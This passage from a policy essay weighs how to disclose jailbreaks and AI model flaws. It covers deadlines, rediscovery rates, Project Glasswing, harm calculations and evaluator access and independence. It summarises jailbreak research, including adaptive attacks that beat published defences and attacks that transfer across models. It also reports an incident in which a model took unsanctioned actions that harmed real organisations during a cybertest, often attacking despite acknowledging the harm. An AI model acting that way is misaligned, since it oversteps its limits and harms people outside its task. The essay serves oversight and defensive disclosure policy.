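The theory behind deadlines, that a maker left alone will tend to patch too late, has stronger support. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public-interest body, such as CERT/CC, that can influence the maker by choosing how long to keep a flaw secret. In the model, this choice affects both the speed and the quality of the patch. Quality matters for jailbreaks because a lab in a hurry could block only the few prompts in the report and treat the problem as solved.

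The largest practical test of a fixed deadline is the record of Google Project Zero (2019), which keeps a running count on its policy page. By 29 July 2025 it had listed 2,131 flaws with a 90-day limit and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch, so makers had fixed 95.5% in time. Since the team introduced its 14-day grace period in 2015, makers have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The large number of fixes during the grace period suggests that many makers timed their work to the deadline.

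The 95.5% figure is slightly too high because it leaves out flaws that the maker refused to fix. Schoen (2022) counted 14 of these among the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, or 3.7%.

Project Zero has no control group, but Google's researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting makers choose when to publish. During that time, many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team reports that one maker responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, though makers may have improved for other reasons. Neowin's *Google Project Zero detected the most vulnerabilities in Microsoft products recently* quotes Project Zero's caution that makers may handle its reports unusually well because they trust them and know the team will publish. An unknown researcher with the same deadline might wait longer for a fix.

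### What attackers gain

The evidence on attackers is less favorable to publication. Bilge and Dumitraș, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws not yet publicly disclosed. These attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so secrecy had not protected the first victims. But after disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

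Project Zero argues that its publications have almost no short-term effect on attackers. A modern attack usually needs a chain of several flaws, and a typical Project Zero report describes only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could probably have found a substitute for the published flaw. The team also points out that attackers face a growing risk of detection once defenders know what to look for.

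This reasoning is plausible for a flaw in a phone's memory management, but it doesn't apply to a working jailbreak, which may be the complete attack. Someone with no technical skill can paste it into a chat window.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret does very little harm unless someone else will find it. If an attacker will find it next week anyway, secrecy only keeps users uninformed. Researchers call a second, independent discovery "rediscovery", and two widely cited studies from 2017 disagree about how common it is.

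RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* used a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 0.87% of them in a typical 90-day period and 5.76% in a typical year. Over all 14 years, the share was 40%. Exploits survived for 6.9 years on average.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two different parties had reported the same flaw to the software's maker. Among 2,679 fairly serious flaws, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures correct a first version that overstated the rates for the two browsers by about three percentage points, partly because Google's automated testing system had duplicated its own reports. In that first version, Herr and colleagues put rediscovery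 in Android at 20% within 90 days, more than twenty times RAND's figure for the same period.

The two studies measured different things. RAND's exploits came from specialists who meant to keep them and may have looked where bug hunters don't. RAND could count a rediscovery only if the second finder made the flaw public, so it missed any spy or criminal who kept quiet. Herr and colleagues studied popular products whose makers pay for reports, which draws many people to the same code. They missed everyone who found a flaw and didn't report it, and they had little chance to see late rediscoveries because makers usually fix a flaw after the first report.

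Jailbreaks probably resemble both groups. Thousands of people try similar tricks on the same few chatbots, so several people are likely to find the same simple jailbreak. An attack that took a government team weeks of work with inside access may be closer to RAND's exploits.

AI has since made rediscovery in software much more common. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said duplicates, which had never happened before, now arrive daily. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer who posts as greg k-h (2026), reported that different groups were finding the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that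 perhaps a third of valid security flaws in Samba, a free file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

Some maintainers have concluded that secrecy is pointless for flaws found with AI. According to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026), the kernel's documented guidance is now to treat such flaws as generally public. Bachmeyer, in the same mailing-list discussion as Bagnall, recommended refusing embargoes for them because the finder can't know who else has run the same tool and kept the result.

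However, Bagnall noted that language models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack, so it has become more important for everyone to patch at the same time. That favours coordinating the fix even when the flaw is unlikely to stay secret.

These counts cover only people who reported what they found, and a second honest finder doesn't prove that an attacker found the same flaw. Some evidence suggests that attackers have shown little interest so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic as of November 2026 and listed known attacks on only two of them.

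### When finding outruns fixing

VulnCheck's figures come from its review of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its Mythos models to look for flaws in other people's software. The project is the best available test of what happens to deadlines when flaws are found faster than anyone can fix them.

Glasswing's results depend on which count one uses. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's public ledger held 37,966 findings on 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's review counted another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. But Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), also updated on 2 November, lists 5,087 flaws reported and 629 patched.

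Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only when its disclosure period ends, which may explain why the ledger marks fewer flaws as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against the dashboard and found that Anthropic's numbers did not support part of it. Measuring fixes against all 37,966 findings is also unfair, because most are unchecked candidates and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported.

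Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That was up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in late May, but over the same period the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

A shortage of people limits both how quickly findings can be checked and how quickly maintainers can handle them. Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It now also sends some findings to maintainers without an independent check. VulnCheck reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service as not being vulnerabilities. Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects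 under a 90-day limit, described their processes as "bursting at the seams". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware.

AI has not yet reduced the work of writing fixes to the same extent. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom blocked every route to the flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and six hard cases are weak evidence about routine ones.

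A deadline works by changing what the maker does first. It can't do much for a volunteer who already spends every evening on security reports, and if the date passes anyway, publication exposes the users without having hurried the repair. Yet a longer embargo is a poor remedy when other people keep finding the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. (The ledger's duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reported findings duplicated the company's own.)

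Fixed deadlines can probably still work for software makers with money and staff. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release had included over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in reporting such cases, but they suggest that a large company can fix more flaws when it wants to. When volunteers maintain the software, a finder should send the worst flaws first, include a tested fix, and hold back the next batch until the maintainer has dealt with the last one.

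An AI lab can handle reports of flaws much more easily than a volunteer software maintainer can. It has paid staff and only a few products, and one improved classifier may stop hundreds of jailbreaks at once, whereas the maintainer has to fix unrelated flaws one at a time. Automated attack tools such as UK AISI's could still produce more reports than a lab can handle. A lab that says it is overloaded should at least publish how many reports are waiting, as Anthropic does for flaws in other people's software.

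### What is different about AI models

A software patch usually removes the faulty code, but a lab usually responds to a jailbreak by retraining the model or a classifier so that the attack works less often, and variants of the attack may still work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, adapting the attack to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. These were mainly academic defences, without the account bans and layers of monitoring that a lab adds, so the result probably overstates how easily a lab's own fix would fail. But it does show that stopping old attacks is weak evidence that a fix will last.

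Peng and colleagues report a more hopeful result in *Rapid Response* (2024). They gave a defender one example of each type of jailbreak, generated many similar ones, and trained a classifier to block them. This cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of more than 240 for the types covered by the examples, and more than 15 for less familiar variants. Working examples are therefore very useful to a defender. But the lab can get them in a private report, and so can its rivals if somebody sends them one, so publication adds little to this benefit unless private sharing between labs has failed.

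Project Zero observes that attackers study software patches to work out the original flaw. A lab that runs its model on its own servers fixes a flaw for every user at once, without giving attackers a patch to study. The lab can also watch for the published attack and ban accounts that try it. Once a fix holds, publishing the attack method is therefore less risky than it would be for most software.

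But the method may still work on somebody else's model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) developed attacks automatically on small open models and then tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded on 66% of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. *STACK* (McKenzie et al., 2025) tested attacks on a model guarded by separate classifiers. An attack refined against the target worked 71% of the time, and one developed without any access to the target worked 33% of the time. Because a jailbreak may or may not transfer, a finder has to test it on the other models before publishing.

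Attackers don't need a jailbreak to misuse an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing, and modified versions are often available to download. In Scale AI's test, the leading open-weight model already answered 44% of forbidden cyber requests. This weakens the case for keeping jailbreaks of open-weight models secret permanently, even though these models can't be recalled or repaired once people have copies. The stronger reason to withhold such a jailbreak is that it may also work on a more capable closed model.

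Transcripts with correct instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after any repair, so a deadline makes no sense for them.

### A worked comparison

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the rediscovery rate and the chance of a fix work together. A finder reports a jailbreak on day 0, and the calculation covers harm from day 90 to the end of the year. It makes these assumptions:

- If the lab has fixed the flaw by day 90, there is no further harm. If it hasn't, the flaw stays open all year.
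- If everyone stays silent, the lab has a 50% chance of fixing the flaw by day 90. A deadline raises that chance.
- If an attacker independently discovers an open flaw, the harm is 50 units.
- If the finder publishes the working method while the flaw is open, the harm is 100 units, because many more people can use it.

Here *r* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers an open flaw during the period, and *d* is the chance of a fix by day 90 under a deadline. Expected harm is 0.5 × *r* × 50 under silence and (1 − *d*) × 100 under a deadline that ends with full publication.

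Under a middle policy, the finder publishes a notice on day 90 but withholds the method. Suppose the notice puts as much pressure on the lab as full publication would, but also leads more attackers to look for the flaw, raising the rediscovery rate by ten percentage points. Expected harm is then (1 − *d*) × (*r* + 0.1) × 50.

| Policy | *r* = 5% | *r* = 20% | *r* = 40% | *r* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
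| Silence | 1.3 | 5 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Method published, 95% chance of a fix | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Method published, 80% chance of a fix | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Method published, 60% chance of a fix | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Notice only, 95% chance of a fix | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Notice only, 80% chance of a fix | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Notice only, 60% chance of a fix | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

If a flaw has a 95% chance of being fixed, roughly Project Zero's record, full publication at the deadline does less harm than silence only when the rediscovery rate is above 20%. Silence would therefore be better at RAND's yearly rate of 5.76%, and publication at Samba's rate of one third, provided that attackers find flaws as often as honest reporters do. If the chance of a fix falls to 80%, the rediscovery rate has to exceed 80% before publication does less harm. With a 60% chance of a fix, publication does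 more harm than silence at any rediscovery rate.

The backlog in open-source software has increased rediscovery, which strengthens the case for publishing, and reduced timely fixes, which weakens it. With these numbers, the drop in timely fixes matters more, because publishing the method makes an unfixed flaw much more harmful.

The notice does much better. If it gives an 80% chance of a fix, it does less harm than silence once the rediscovery rate passes about 7%. If the chance is 60%, the rate has to pass 40%. Below those rates the notice does more harm than silence, because the faster fix doesn't make up for the extra attackers. If the notice doesn't hurry the lab, it does more harm than silence at any rediscovery rate. Full publication would have to put much more pressure on the lab than a notice does to do as well.

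This result depends heavily on the assumed harm of 100 units. If the published method were only one of several steps in an attack, as in most of Project Zero's reports, the harm might be closer to 20. Full publication with an 80% chance of a fix would then be better than silence at any rediscovery rate above 16%. This is why Project Zero can justify publishing details that the finder of a universal jailbreak should withhold.

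The case for publication is weaker when a jailbreak transfers between models. Suppose it works on three labs' models, each lab independently has the same chances as before of fixing it, and an attacker needs only one unpatched model. Even if each lab has a 95% chance of meeting the deadline, there is a 14% chance that at least one misses it. The rediscovery rate at which full publication breaks even with silence then rises from 20% to about 33%.

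Nobody outside the labs knows the rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. The labs could estimate it better than software makers can estimate the rate for flaws in their own products, because labs can search past conversations for a newly reported method and see whether someone had already used it. Privacy rules and deleted records would limit the search, but even a rough figure would help settle whether publication helps defenders more than attackers.

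### Which findings to publish

Scores are the easiest case. For a model already on sale, they help buyers compare products and put pressure on the lab. An attacker learns mainly which model to try first, which a determined attacker could find out by trying several. Scores should therefore come out on release day or soon after testing, unless they identify the exact subject on which a safeguard fails.

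Publishing that a flaw exists is nearly as safe. Project Zero argues that attackers learn nothing useful from hearing that someone has reported a flaw in a large piece of software, since all such software has flaws. People who follow AI already assume that models can be jailbroken. News of a universal jailbreak may still encourage attackers to keep trying, and the extra ten points in the calculation represent that risk. A short notice is worth the risk if it names a deadline that the lab can realistically meet.

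A severity judgement is more useful to both sides, because hospitals and attackers can use it to decide whether a flaw is worth acting on. It is also easy to get wrong. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Makers have a motive to rate flaws low and finders to rate them high, so a published rating should show both judgements and the criteria behind them. For a model already in use, the severity rating belongs with the scores.

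The working method should go privately to every affected lab at once. A general description can be published once the fix has held against new variants on all affected models, or sooner if a second group finds the same attack, because secrecy then protects users less and less. If a lab misses the deadline, the finder can publish the delay, the scores and advice for customers, which would embarrass the lab without helping attackers. The exact prompts should stay private for as long as they work on any capable model, and transcripts that contain real weapons instructions should never be published.

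## Would labs still give access if they lost control of the findings?

A rule about who may publish a finding matters only if somebody can make the finding. Testing before release is voluntary in Britain and the United States, so a lab that dislikes a tester's publication policy can decline the next test. People who favour lab control conclude that testers who insist on publishing will lose their access, and that the public will then know even less than it does under secrecy.

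A lab's threat to withhold access has little force for models already on sale, because a tester can reach them without the lab's help. The lab has real leverage only over access that ordinary customers can't get.

### What each level of access reveals

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access gives the tester full access to inspect every internal calculation and retrain the model. The tester may also get information about how the lab built and protected the model.

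Each addition lets the tester find something new, and most expose the lab to a new risk.

| What the tester gets | What it can reveal | What the lab risks |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Attacks that get past every defence a customer would meet | Little, since attackers have the product too |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who had defeated all the defences | Misuse by a dishonest tester |
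| The model's written reasoning | Whether a poor answer shows inability or reluctance, and any dangerous plans | Rivals learning from the reasoning |
| The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or tools that work on them | Abilities that return after a little retraining, and flaws that questions alone would miss | Theft or copying of the model |
| Information about training and safeguards | Subjects the lab forgot to test, and claims that don't hold up | Loss of trade secrets, and a guide to its defences |

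Most outside evaluators get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The AI Security Institute says it needs more to judge how dangerous a model could be. It asks for a "helpful only" version, which the lab has not trained to refuse, and the ability to switch off other safeguards and retrain the model through the lab's interface. It also wants regular conversations with the engineers who know the model best.

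Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage the security risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. A lab can also let testers run white-box experiments through an interface without giving them the weights. But the paper also lists the risk of damage to the lab's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public. Only suppressing or softening the finding would reduce that risk, which a secure reading room doesn't do, so publication rules can't avoid this part of the labs' concern.

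Lack of time limits a tester as much as lack of access does. The UK AI Security Institute's lightest tests are automated and take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Its most thorough tests, which include full expert red teaming, can take several weeks. Yet Charnock and colleagues report that the institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, though nobody has settled how similar the two must be.

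A lab that wants fewer embarrassing findings can therefore offer a government five days of black-box access instead of refusing a test, and still tell customers that a government examined the model.

### Transcripts, questions and copies

When a lab hosts the model, every question the tester sends passes through the lab's computers. The lab can keep the questions and train on them unless it has given the guarantee against logging that UK AISI asks for. A lab watching the test live could also see which attack was starting to work and block it before the tester finished.

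However, the lab has decent reason to watch the test, because a model without safeguards could help a dishonest tester with a real cyberattack. One compromise would be an automatic alarm and a sealed log that either side could open only with the other's consent or after an accident. When the test ends, the lab needs the transcripts of successful attacks to reproduce them. It has a much weaker claim to the failed attempts and the unused questions, which the tester may want to use on the next model.

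FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong when the parties leave this unclear. The research organization Epoch AI released it in November 2024 and kept most of the problems private so that models could not learn the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the work, which its contract had stopped it from saying earlier. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

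In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch later said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch was preparing 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not see. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it that April. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was a different model from the one OpenAI had announced, the announced model had been given more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

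But outsiders had no good way to check, and OpenAI couldn't easily clear itself. A tester can avoid this problem by withholding a random share of the questions from everyone, including whoever pays for the test, and comparing scores on the withheld and shared questions. A lab that had trained on the shared questions would do suspiciously well on them. If government testers used a lab's money or servers without withholding questions this way, their scores would be open to the same doubt.

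Copies of the model raise the opposite worry, because the tester holds something the lab wants back. A government that tests through the lab's interface never holds the weights, but one that tests on an isolated classified network may need its own copy. The lab would want to know who could use the copy, whether another agency could borrow it for spying, and when the government would delete it. A second copy also gives thieves another target, though the lab's own copy is hardly safe. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told *The Guardian* that the labs' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

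Immediate deletion also makes disputes over a finding hard to settle, because nobody can repeat the test if the lab replaces or withdraws the model. The lab could keep the tested version available to the tester for, say, a year after publication, without giving the government a permanent copy.

### Access from 2024 to 2026

Labs were slow to give UK AISI early access even before it had published anything critical about a named model. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that companies were pressing the institute to explain what tests it would run, how long they would take and how it would report problems. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading labs had not given the institute early access to their newest models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's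 president of global affairs, objected to having to satisfy every country separately and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

Fear of publication probably caused little of this delay, since UK AISI then promised to publish only selected results and did not name the models. The labs' stated complaints were about logistics and duplication. An institute can address these complaints by telling labs its timetable in advance and sharing work with other governments.

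UK AISI then gained more access while publishing more. By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, and it later published reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that labs will shut out any tester who publishes. It doesn't show how much publication the labs would tolerate, because UK AISI may have left out the findings most likely to make them withdraw access.

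In the United States, the number of labs with testing agreements rose from two in 2024 to five in May 2026. This is limited evidence that labs would give access without control of the findings, because they may have signed expecting the results to stay private. The White House reportedly paused CAISI's public reports a month later. The labs may also have signed to avoid a stricter requirement. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering requiring official clearance for new models. Meta was not among the five, and officials were still pressing it in June to join the voluntary review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

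UK AISI's incident report of 4 August 2026 on Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the best test so far of how a lab reacts to a damaging report. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

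Anthropic did not cut off UK AISI's access to Mythos 5. The institute went on to study the model in simulated repeats of the evaluation, and both organizations published their analyses on 23 October. Writing for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported bluntly that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They also found similar problems in other companies' models, which may have made the report easier for Anthropic to accept. The institute's own test had also gone wrong, so neither party could put all the blame on the other.

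### The American request of September 2026

Between those two publications, Anthropic launched a new model, Mythos 5.1, without giving UK AISI access to test it. The launch came on 1 September, four weeks after the incident report. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays the *Financial Times*' report that Anthropic had let similar American organizations test the model. UK AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

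Later reporting points to the American government, although the timing suggests retaliation. On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official justified the request to Politico by saying that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing a model with partners, and that the labs were "American companies".

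Anthropic appears to have complied. It said at launch that only a set of American organizations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access. There is no similar evidence about OpenAI, which declined to comment to Bloomberg. UK AISI published its critical report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico's story, so the request didn't stop the institute from reporting on a model it had managed to test.

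The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American labs could again share unreleased models with UK AISI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, citing the *Telegraph*, adds that the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied for the change and that it also covered Google DeepMind. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the labs to stop sharing, but Politico and Bloomberg's British source describe a request, and no published order has emerged.

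The British tests did resume. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, drew on the institute's pre-deployment testing, which included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model it had missed. The institute again published unwelcome findings, and it named models. The gap therefore affected one Anthropic model and lasted a matter of weeks.

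None of the American officials' stated reasons concerned what UK AISI might publish, and the institute could not have kept its access by promising Anthropic more secrecy. Anthropic may have been glad of an excuse so soon after the August report, but its cooperation in October makes that less likely. The episode is better evidence that a lab's home government can cut off a foreign tester even when the lab and the tester are willing to continue.

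The labs had reason to take such a request seriously. In June the same White House office, with the science office, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first request of its kind before a launch. The request came two weeks after the export-control directive to Anthropic, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* observes that working with the government on a launch no longer seemed very voluntary. By July, officials were also choosing which companies got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest cyber models, according to CNBC sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

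### When a lab will say yes

In a simple model, a lab grants access when *B* > *p* × *C*, where *B* is the benefit of the test to the lab, such as free expert help and more trust from customers, *p* is the chance that the test leads to a damaging publication, and *C* is the harm that publication would do to the lab. Anything that makes refusal worse for the lab has the same effect as increasing *B*.

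Suppose a full test is worth 10 units to the lab and has a 20% chance of producing a damaging report. The lab would lose 100 units if the report appeared while the flaw was still open, but only 40 if it had fixed the flaw first. The table applies some rules to this invented case.

| Rule | Benefit plus cost of refusing | Expected cost of publication | Does the lab accept a full test? |
|---|---|---|---|
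| The lab can block the report, with a 2% chance of a leak | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| The tester publishes at once | 10 | 20 | No |
| The tester waits 90 days, with a 95% chance of a fix by then | 10 | 8.6 | Yes |
| The tester waits 90 days, with an 80% chance of a fix by then | 10 | 10.4 | No |
| The tester publishes at once, but the government buys only tested models, which is worth 15 | 25 | 20 | Yes |
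| The tester publishes at once, but refusing carries a 50% chance of a fine of 60 | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| The same fine, with only a 10% chance of enforcement | 16 | 20 | No |

An embargo makes the most difference for labs that fix flaws quickly, because they lose little by accepting a deadline they are confident of meeting. A lab that expects to miss the deadline has a reason to refuse testing. Buyers could learn something from these refusals if they knew which labs had made them. The press reported that UK AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 within about a week of the model's launch. A government could make such disclosure routine by listing every new model it had asked to test and each lab's answer, without revealing any flaws.

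The condition also overstates what a lab loses by letting official testers publish, because somebody else may expose the same flaw. If there was already a 12% chance of a damaging report from outsiders, and the official test raises the chance of one to 20%, the test adds only eight percentage points. The lab's expected loss from the test is then 8 units instead of 20, and it should accept even a tester who publishes at once. This argument is strongest for flaws that anyone could find in the public product, and much weaker for findings that depend on the lab's private documents or on a version without safeguards.

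However, the lab can also offer a worse test. Suppose five days of black-box access is worth 8 units to the lab and carries only a 5% chance of a damaging report. At 100 units per report, the expected loss is 5, so the lab gains 3 units even if the tester publishes at once. With these numbers, a tester who insists on publication gets a shallower test, and nobody would see a refusal. Procurement and law have the same weakness if they only require "a test". The lab in the table would obey the well-enforced law by offering five days, because a full test would leave it 10 units worse off.

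So a rule that compels access has to specify how much. The EU code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with little information may be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in ability needs grey-box access. They would reserve white-box access for cases such as a step-change in ability or a release decision that depends on the results. A purchasing contract could set similar levels, along with a minimum number of days and the version the tester must receive.

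Governments have little experience so far with compulsory access to AI models. The European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model only since August 2026. Banking has a longer record, and American banks can't refuse their supervisors access. The Federal Reserve publishes each large bank's stress-test results by name every year but keeps examiners' detailed reports confidential. Banks still lobby hard over how the tests work, but they can't respond to a poor result by skipping the next test.

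A bank's supervisor usually belongs to the country where the bank does business. UK AISI mostly tests models from American companies. If Parliament gave UK AISI a legal right to see those models before release, another request like September's would force a lab to break British law, defy Washington, or launch the model everywhere except Britain.

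## Can any party be trusted to report against its own interest?

A tester with full access, plenty of time and the right to publish can still write a softer report than the evidence warrants. The tester may want another invitation from the lab, or may work for a ministry that promotes the industry under test. Nearly everyone who handles a finding has a motive like this, so pointing one out proves little. It is more useful to ask whether a party has distorted, delayed or withheld a result, and how anyone found out.

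### Labs and their evaluators

A lab that pays an evaluator can take the next contract elsewhere. An evaluator who works for free still needs access to the next unreleased model, which the lab can refuse without giving a reason. A lab with a right to review the findings also has power over how they are written.

Two well-known evaluators have opposite policies on payment. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading labs, but it accepts a large amount of free use of the companies' models. Its supporters include UK AISI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. That connection gives METR only a remote motive to favor Anthropic, and there is no sign that it has affected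 METR's work.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes the other approach. Apollo generally charges its clients a fair market price, because it thinks evaluators should earn a living as they do in older industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants or investments from companies it tests. Employees with a financial interest in a lab stay out of that lab's evaluation. Apollo also redacts sensitive material from its own publications. A market fee is at least visible and stays the same whatever the result, though a firm that depends on fees from a handful of labs can't afford to lose many of those clients.

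METR's history suggests that rights of review matter more than payment. Its first pilots, on GPT-4 and an early Claude, were unpaid, but non-disclosure agreements gave it no right to disclose what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* therefore asks people not to call those pilots audits. In September 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days, again without pay. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card (METR, 2026).

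Anthropic had even more power over a review that METR published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole piece. Anthropic cut nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. But readers can't tell whether the reviewers wrote a milder first draft because they knew about the veto. A list of redactions doesn't show that kind of self-restraint, and usually only the evaluator can reveal it.

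For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. None of the companies could block the report, but each could redact or anonymize its own non-public information. METR objected only to redactions it thought especially important, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the labs had affected such decisions.

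That distortion has been demonstrated, although by METR's account it was mild. The exit terms are more worrying, because any company could leave the pilot without METR announcing it, up until the company approved the use of its information. The lab with the worst results would have had the most reason to leave. The four named companies stayed, but outsiders can't know whether a fifth joined and then left.

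By November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could give its broadest conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

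On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's redaction rights covered that review too, so a reviewer may still disagree with a lab that has the right to cut secrets from its report.

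METR's choice of models also shows a drawback of cooperating with the labs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three without a company's involvement, all on Chinese models. The most likely explanation is convenience, since anyone can download those models. Even so, the list includes no report on an American model whose developer did not take part.

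### Changing the terms of evaluation

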